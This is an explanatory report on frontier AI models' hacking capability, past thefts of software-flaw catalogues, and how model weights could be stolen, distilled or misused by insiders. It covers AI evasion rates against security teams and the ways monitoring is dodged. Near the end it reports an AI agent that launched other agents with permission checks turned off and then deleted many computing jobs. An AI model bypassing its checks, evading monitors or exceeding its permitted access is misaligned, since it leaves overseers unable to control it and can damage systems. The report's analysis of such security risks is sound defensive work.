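Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did almost as well a few weeks later. The later version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners then doubled the original score. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, this version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete.

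| Result published | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
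| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December results come from a much harder network called Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps to resemble a company that does sensitive research. It has separate zones for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. Unlike in the earlier simulations, AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research zone.

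Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The table leaves out one GPT-6 Astra attempt that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

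OpenAI's safeguards were off in these tests, so an ordinary customer should not be able to get the same results, but a thief with the weights might. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that other companies' models have not yet been run on the test, so it is unclear how the newest Claude models would do.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether the two models had started a new, faster trend.

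In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading models that anyone can download 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, the best such model AISI had tested, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at roughly $46 per attempt compared with $85 for Opus. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects downloadable models to reach the level of the two Astra models during 2027.

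### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. The median attack took 15 hours, which would have given such a team a long time to notice something. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

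The best available figures on evasion come from Irregular. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its attempts at evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was much better than Sol at nearly everything else. Evasion is the one part of an attack in which the autumn models have shown almost no progress, but a success rate of about half is still a concern.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in its set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

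Real networks are also messier than Zero Energy, which was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Such features can break an exploit that worked in the laboratory or give the attacker an easier way in. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

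The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading source code, but many flaws arise only from the way an organisation has set up and connected its software. The Decoder reports that in XBOW's tests, taking away the running system hurt the model's results more than taking away the source code did, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. Someone with a stolen catalogue can rehearse an attack on a copy of the flawed program, but they can't fully rehearse it on the victim's network without entering that network and risking discovery.

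An attacker also needs an exploit that works reliably on someone else's computer. A failed attempt can crash the target and alert its owner, and the attacker may get only one try. Reliability matters much less while developing the exploit, because the attacker can run a model in private until it produces one. It therefore matters little that Anthropic counted a flaw as exploited if one of three attempts worked.

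Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a known V8 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues. However, this was only one flaw, in a component running by itself, and the model had access to the exact version.

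## What happened when catalogues of unpatched flaws were stolen before?

The public knows of at least five thefts of secret collections of software flaws. Two of the victims, Microsoft and Mozilla, make widely used software. A third, F5, sells systems that manage traffic between the internet and a company's applications. The other two were the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which collected flaws to use them.

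| Owner | What the thief took | Way in | Unnoticed for | Still unpatched | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | descriptions of flaws | employees' computers | not public | number not public | disputed |
| Mozilla | descriptions of flaws | a reused password | about a year, perhaps two | 10 severe flaws | one |
| NSA | finished exploits | not public | perhaps three years | few by the time of publication | WannaCry, NotPetya and others |
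| CIA | hacking tools and their documents | an employee | about 11 months | number not public | no large outbreak |
| F5 | source code and descriptions of flaws | reportedly F5's own product | at least a year | number not public | none firmly linked |

### Microsoft and Mozilla

In early 2013 Microsoft discovered that a skilled hacking group had broken into the database where the company tracked flaws in its own software, including Windows. The database described critical flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and it had little protection beyond a password. The group had used a flaw in Java to take over employees' Macintosh computers, then moved from those into the company's network. The public found out in October 2017, when five former employees described the theft to Reuters (article carried in Interaksyon's *BACK IN 2013*, 2017).

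At the time, Microsoft's *Recent Cyberattacks* (2013) told customers only that malicious software had infected "a small number of computers". The company separated the database from its main network and added a second login check. According to the former employees, Microsoft probably fixed the stolen flaws within months.

Whether the thieves used the flaws in the meantime is still disputed. Microsoft compared the dates of break-ins at other organisations with the dates when flaws entered its database and when it patched them. The former employees said attackers had used some of those flaws, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. That conclusion helped the company justify keeping the theft secret.

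Three of the five thought the study had too little data to settle the matter. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to see when attacks began, but sophisticated attacks usually don't cause crashes, and computers that hold government secrets are the least likely to send such reports. So the study could easily have missed the attacks that mattered most.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published much more about its own loss. Its bug database, Bugzilla, is mostly public, but only certain accounts can read about sensitive security flaws. One account holder had apparently reused their password on another website, and an attacker got it through a data breach there. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) announced the theft on 4 September 2015. The earliest access Mozilla could confirm was in September 2014, but there were some signs of access a year earlier.

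Bugzilla's logs showed which entries the attacker had opened and when. Of the 185 private entries, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to software security, 22 described minor security issues, and 53 described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 43 of the severe vulnerabilities in the released version of Firefox before the attacker read about them, which left ten that the attacker could have used.

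For these ten, Mozilla counted the days from the moment the attacker opened the entry until a Firefox release fixed the flaw.

| Number of flaws | Days open, each | Days open, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 7 | under 14 |
| 5 | 7 to 36 | 35 to 180 |
| 1 | 131 | 131 |
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 1 | 335 | 335 |

The three slowest fixes add up to 623 days, and the other seven add up to less than 194 days, even at the slow end of their ranges. The three slowest therefore account for at least 76% of the total exposure, and for about 95% if the other seven were at the fast end. If Mozilla had fixed each of the three within 36 days, the total would have fallen by more than half.

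But the only attack that Mozilla connected to the theft used one of the seven flaws it fixed faster. On 5 August 2015 a user reported that an advertisement on a Russian news site was attacking Firefox. The exploit searched visitors' computers for sensitive files and sent them to a server that appeared to be in Ukraine, according to Mozilla's *Firefox exploit found in the wild* (2015). Mozilla released a patch the next day. Fixing the three flaws that took longest sooner would have removed most of the attacker's opportunities, but it would not have prevented this attack. The count also leaves out the extra exposure of people who updated late.

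Mozilla fixed the last of the ten flaws on 27 August and announced the theft eight days later. It reset the passwords of all privileged users, required a second login step, reduced what each account could read and began checking more closely what those users did.

The attacker also had unlucky timing. Holley, who worked on Firefox at the time, recalls that the team was just finishing a project that removed the underlying cause of many flaws. The project eliminated similar flaws nearby as well as the reported ones, so an attacker who used an example in Bugzilla to look for others like it would probably have found none.

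### F5

F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, according to Claims Journal (2025). Its main product, BIG-IP, handles the traffic to their applications and controls who can access them.

On 9 August 2025 F5 learned that a group working for a foreign government had broken into its BIG-IP development systems. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for US financial regulators, reports that the intruders copied parts of BIG-IP's source code, information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reports that people who spoke to Bloomberg blamed state-backed hackers from China. Claims Journal reports that the hackers first got in through BIG-IP software in 2023, which would mean F5 took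 roughly two years to notice.

F5 announced the theft on 15 October, 67 days after it found out. The US Justice Department had approved a delay in September. The announcement came with software updates that fixed 44 flaws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. F5 did not say how many of these the intruders had read about. The company's security chief wrote in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times in the first week. He also admitted that the company's protections had been strong in some places and weak in others.

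FedRAMP (2025), a US government security programme, quotes an emergency directive in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA called the thieves "an imminent threat to federal networks". CISA was worried about the source code as well as the list of flaws. A thief can search the code for new flaws, so the code stays useful after F5 has patched every flaw on the list.

F5 said in October 2025 that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or that let an attacker run code remotely. That month it patched CVE-2025-53521, which it thought attackers could use only to interrupt service. The flaw later turned out to be critical and to let attackers run code remotely. In March 2026 F5 raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, and attackers were already exploiting it, according to NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). ThaiCERT's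 *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reported in April that more than 14,000 systems were still at risk, about six months after the patch.

It isn't known whether this flaw was in the stolen files. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) points out that F5 hasn't said when the attacks began, so attackers may have taken over some customers' systems before the patch came out. The October patch worked, but customers who read that the flaw could only interrupt service had less reason to install it quickly.

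In September 2026 attackers used another critical flaw in the same part of BIG-IP, this time before F5 had a patch. It affects only systems with one set-up. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) lists the affected versions, which include two of the four that F5 had told customers to install after the theft, as well as older ones. The flaw was therefore probably in the code when the intruders had access. They could have found it there, but someone with only the finished product could also have found it, and there is no public evidence either way.

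### The NSA and the CIA

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools and offered to auction more. The tools in the first batch attacked firewalls, and Cisco confirmed that one of them used a flaw in its products that the company hadn't known about. The newest files in the batch dated from 2013, so someone may have had them for three years. The public has never learned how the tools left the agency. In September 2016 Reuters reported that investigators were considering whether an NSA operative had left some of them on a remote computer by mistake.

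The Shadow Brokers published their most harmful batch on 14 April 2017. It included EternalBlue, a finished exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The Washington Post reported a month later that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak. Microsoft said that none of the Windows exploits in the batch worked against a supported version of Windows with the latest updates.

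Attackers then used the NSA's flaws and code to spread WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, as Silicon UK recounts. WannaCry locked people's files, demanded a ransom, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It struck Ukraine first and then international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

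In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer in the unit that built the agency's hacking tools, copied the unit's archives using administrator access he was no longer supposed to have. He gave them to WikiLeaks, and the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

An internal CIA task force reported that October that Schulte had taken somewhere between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It couldn't be more exact because the system didn't record what its users did. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and no effective control stopped them from copying files to removable drives. The task force also thought the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the files had gone quietly to a foreign government.

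WikiLeaks published mostly documents and held back the working exploit code. Even so, Cisco found a critical flaw in 318 of its network switch models by studying the documents. It had no patch until May, so when it warned customers on 17 March, it advised them to turn off the affected feature. Attackers could study the same pages, but no outbreak like WannaCry followed. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

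### Why the NSA tools did most of their damage after the patch

Until April 2017 few people had EternalBlue, and they had a reason to use it sparingly. Every attack with a secret exploit risks revealing it to the victim, who may then report the flaw or copy the exploit. For example, the security company Symantec found that a hacking group linked to China was using versions of some NSA tools in March 2016, and thought the group had probably captured them during an NSA attack.

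After the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, anyone could download a tested exploit and build it into their own malicious program without understanding the flaw. Mozilla's thief had only descriptions of flaws and had to understand them and write exploits alone. Readers of Vault 7 mostly had to do the same, and relatively few people could in 2017.

Most of the computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the patch at any time in the previous two months. Unsupported versions of Windows, such as XP, were a small part of the problem. Microsoft at first offered the general public no patch for them, and released one only when WannaCry was already spreading.

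WannaCry and NotPetya also spread by themselves from one computer to the next, so a single unpatched computer could endanger a whole organisation. NotPetya's makers first reached their victims by tampering with an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware then collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so a company that had updated nearly all of its machines could still lose them.

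The March patch nevertheless prevented a much larger disaster. Without it, the Shadow Brokers would have published a working exploit against hundreds of millions of computers that nobody could yet update. The NSA had apparently kept the flaw secret for five years and reported it only after losing control of it, but Windows users still had a month to install the patch before the exploit was published, and two months before WannaCry.

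The damage seems to have depended less on whether the thief was an insider than on what happened to the files afterwards. Schulte took far more than the attacker at Mozilla, yet the known harm from Vault 7 was modest, partly because WikiLeaks held back the exploits. Inside access mattered more for the theft itself, because Schulte knew where the archives were and could copy all of them at once. The outsiders at Mozilla and F5 had access for a year or more, so they could read about new flaws as engineers entered them.

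There are only five cases, and they are unlikely to be typical, because a thief who uses the files quietly instead of publishing them may never be discovered. The Microsoft theft became public only after four years, when five former employees talked about it. Other thefts have probably stayed secret, and nobody can say how much damage they did.

### How an AI developer's catalogue compares

The thieves who broke into Mozilla and F5 exploited weaknesses that any large company might have, such as a reused password, and both companies took a long time to notice. An AI developer's catalogue could be stolen in the same way. Its entries also resemble those in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, because they describe where a flaw is and how to reproduce it.

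Mozilla's thief found ten severe flaws that were still open, whereas Anthropic's catalogue contains thousands of flaws with no known patch. Bugzilla keeps its records after a repair, so 81% of the severe flaws the attacker read about were already fixed. By early November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported.

Mozilla, Microsoft and F5 could also fix the stolen flaws themselves, because the flaws were in their own products. After one last release from Mozilla, the stolen information was useless against anyone who had updated. Anthropic can suggest patches, but it depends on the maintainers of hundreds of projects to accept and release them. After a theft it would have to warn all of them, and many would be hearing about their flaws for the first time. F5 kept its theft secret for 67 days while it prepared updates. Hundreds of teams, many of them volunteers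 who work in public, would be unlikely to keep a secret that long.

A thief could also combine flaws from the catalogue. The useful entries in Bugzilla all concerned Mozilla's own products, and the flaw used in the 2015 attack let the attacker read files but not run programs. A catalogue that covers browsers, operating systems and servers might contain the second and third flaws that a complete attack often needs.

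The F5 case is in one respect a better guide to Anthropic's partners than to Anthropic itself. Partners that search their own private code have both the code and a list of its flaws, as F5 did. Stealing the source code of open-source software adds nothing, because anyone can already read it. The mistake over CVE-2025-53521 is relevant to all of them, because they also choose what to repair first by how severe a flaw looks. A thief with time to study an entry rated "low" might discover that it is worse.

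Having to write exploits probably limited the damage at Mozilla, but that is a smaller obstacle now that models can write some of them. Many entries in a stolen catalogue might never lead to an attack, but a handful of exploits caused most of the harm from the Shadow Brokers' April batch.

An AI developer could also face the problem Microsoft had in 2013. If attackers began using flaws from its catalogue, the developer might be unable to tell whether they had stolen the catalogue or found the flaws themselves, because other people with similar models can find many of the same flaws. With detailed access logs like Mozilla's, it could at least see which entries a thief had opened and warn the maintainers of that software first.

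## How could a model's weights be stolen, and how well are they guarded?

Someone with stolen weights can use the model to search for new software flaws as often as their hardware allows, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, shut it off or take it back.

A developer cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model. This matters most in long attacks, because an attacker who works in small steps may never send a request that looks harmful by itself. To catch such attackers on its own service, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic says it caught several attacks only by looking for such patterns.

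### What the thief still needs

A thief would need a lot of computer memory to run a stolen frontier model. Developers don't publish the size of their best models, but one with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the thief would need 25 of them just to load the model, and many more to search a lot of software quickly. A well-funded criminal group could buy or rent 25 chips, but at a larger scale, hardware may limit even a state. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported doubts in June that China had solved the computing and infrastructure problems of competing at the frontier.

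The thief also needs software that puts the weights together correctly and spreads the work over many chips. Developers write much of this software themselves and keep it private, so the thief would have to steal it too or find experienced engineers to rebuild it. Other people would have to choose targets and test what the model finds. All this takes time, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the frontier, so a slow thief could end up with a model little better than the free ones.

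The weights' size also makes them harder to steal. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, though the exact limit isn't public. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying two terabytes would take about 185 days. The same limit would hardly protect the catalogue. If each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings took up ten kilobytes, a thief could copy them all in about 50 minutes.

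### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 experts and proposed five levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | a second login step, a log of access to sensitive data |
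| SL2 | professional hackers who make a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

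In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing protections might take about five years to develop and install.

Because the levels depend on the attacker, a company that changes nothing can drop to a lower level as attackers improve. RAND calls for four independent layers at SL4 partly because states have large numbers of zero-days. A criminal group with a stolen catalogue would also have large numbers of them, and one with a model like GLM-5.3 could look for its own. The measures that RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 therefore probably protect less well against criminals now than they did then.

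RAND found 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, in nine groups. Four groups involve ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code through a software flaw, using stolen or guessed passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software. Three more are eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical break-ins, and attacks through suppliers. In the last group, a thief can bribe or blackmail people, or place them in jobs at the company.

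Strong protection against one group of attacks doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company can guard its data centre perfectly and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten backup.

Some of the 38 routes are open to almost anyone, but eight are probably feasible only for states. According to RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. These odds assume a target with only SL1 protection, and an attacker who succeeds may still be several steps from the weights.

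The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave. Some considered this extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would get in the way of legitimate work without stopping theft.

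### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or slightly below it, citing two people familiar with the security assessments. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, also said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

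ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) interprets the rating to mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by advanced states. That slightly overstates their security if they are below SL3, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders and is meant to stop criminal groups only if they make no more than a moderate effort. A company between the two levels has only part of the protection it needs against its own employees and the best criminal hackers.

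Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state hackers needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had made a similar admission in its August risk report. Its security standard, called ASL-3, is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or states that use new chains of zero-days, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, "sophisticated insiders" meant people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

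The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 by itself, because it thinks a developer that held back alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. None of the policy's four danger thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so a model's skill at hacking doesn't by itself trigger a higher security standard, although it is one of the main reasons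 to steal the model.

Anthropic has been doing more than the policy requires. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that other companies were finding problems on a similar scale. The fixes are progress, but a thief who got in before them would have had many weaknesses to exploit.

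*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when its security is good enough. The writer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

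Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic now hosts outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages similar steps elsewhere. Each evaluator with this access is also one more person whose account a thief could try to take over.

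OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. It let fewer employees see new algorithms, moved much of its technology onto isolated systems, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked internet connections that nobody had specifically approved, according to Babel's *OpenAI посилює безпеку, щоб захиститися від шпигунства з боку Китаю*. OpenAI also accepts in its safety framework that models it uses only internally may need more security than those it releases, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers unusual among developers. The principle is sensible because a developer's unreleased models are often its best.

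Going much higher on RAND's scale would slow the companies down. Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted, thinks they won't do enough voluntarily and should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

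### Insiders and people who pose as them

Some OpenAI employees began warning about weak internal security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The Reuters article, carried by The Indian Express, describes a single shared store that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

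OpenAI replied that the store contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict controls. If so, an ordinary employee could not have copied a model from the store, but might still have found information that would help someone run one. OpenAI has since put a senior executive in charge of securing its internal systems. One source said that he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to the task in August 2026.

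On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These allegations are unproven, and Reuters' account doesn't mention any theft of weights. In a separate case in January, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit China.

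An outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, so RAND expects measures against insiders to stop many outside hackers too. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

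In late October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records, which sounds much less serious. Neither break-in is known to have reached any weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some said the number had to be in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical. A narrow interface that lets people use the weights but not copy them would reduce the number who need direct access.

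Monitoring can help catch an insider, but it has gaps. Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and that agent started others with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic noticed only because one of those agents deleted many computing jobs, apparently by mistake. A careful thief would try to avoid such a visible disruption. The company has since blocked this way of bypassing the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

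### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's restricted frontier weights. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the Financial Times report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

Nevo and colleagues counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of a model among the most capable of its time leaked irretrievably. In the best-known leak, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked an older model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks began with people outside the company who had legitimately received a copy. Approved users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models don't receive a copy, so those models are less likely to leak this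 way.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* describes an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The report's writers said they had learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but they didn't name the company or say what was taken. War on the Rocks (2025) cites the same report for the view that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights. That is a judgement about what Chinese spies can do, and it doesn't identify a stolen model.

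The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Advanced state hackers often stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The 2013 theft from Microsoft stayed secret for more than four years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it secretly, because open use could reveal the theft.

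### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't reach the weights can still copy part of what a model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of carefully chosen questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model only approximates the stronger one, and is likely to be best at the kinds of task the questions covered. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that distillation gets around most of the defences described above because the weights never leave the original developer's servers.

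In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with Claude. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* gives the figures as more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, which could easily look like a busy customer's activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers from its models.

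The Next Web reports that DeepSeek was after logic and alignment techniques, and that Moonshot was after coding, computer vision and the ability to carry out tasks independently. None of these is cyberattack skill as such, so this reporting doesn't establish the publication's conclusion that Chinese companies are copying the ability to find software flaws.

There is better evidence that distillation could pass on hacking skill. Anthropic trained some models on records of Claude's ordinary use, with and without its defences against distillation. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and cyber tasks, which implies that training on undefended records had improved their hacking. This fits Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvement at writing and reasoning about code. A company that copies Claude's coding ability might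 therefore gain some hacking ability unintentionally.

How much the Chinese companies gained this way is unknown. Lawfare reports that an evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 competitive with leading US models on structured cyber tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Distillation could explain this if it passed on general skills more easily than expert ones, but Moonshot could also have reached the same level by itself. The strongest downloadable hacking model in the published tests, GLM-5.3, came from Zhipu AI, which was not one of the three companies Anthropic accused. Distillers also could query Mythos Preview only with an approved user's access, and Claude's safeguards block many hacking requests from ordinary accounts.

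Anthropic hides some of the material that is most useful for distillation. It shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites many of Claude's explanations of what it is doing between steps. In August the full set of defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. In its August report, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities become harder.

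## What can an insider or an approved user do without stealing the model?

Anyone with permission to use a restricted model can ask it to find flaws and write exploits, then keep the answers. The developer can record the requests and close the account if it recognises the misuse. Recognising it is difficult because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it.

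| Person | What they can reach | Main checks | Traces they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | unreleased models, perhaps versions without safeguards, and for some the catalogue | internal permissions and monitoring | internal logs, where the company keeps them |
| Contractor's or partner's employee | models under test, or findings sent for checking | the contractor's own security as well as the developer's | records split between two companies |
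| Approved user | a restricted model with fewer refusals | vetting, monitoring, loss of the account | stored requests under a verified name |
| Ordinary customer | a public model with full safeguards | refusals, filters, a search for suspicious patterns | requests under a name that may be false or stolen |

Employees get access to a model before anyone else, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. Logging is the main way to catch an employee who uses a model for private attacks, but Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that it did not log everyone's use.

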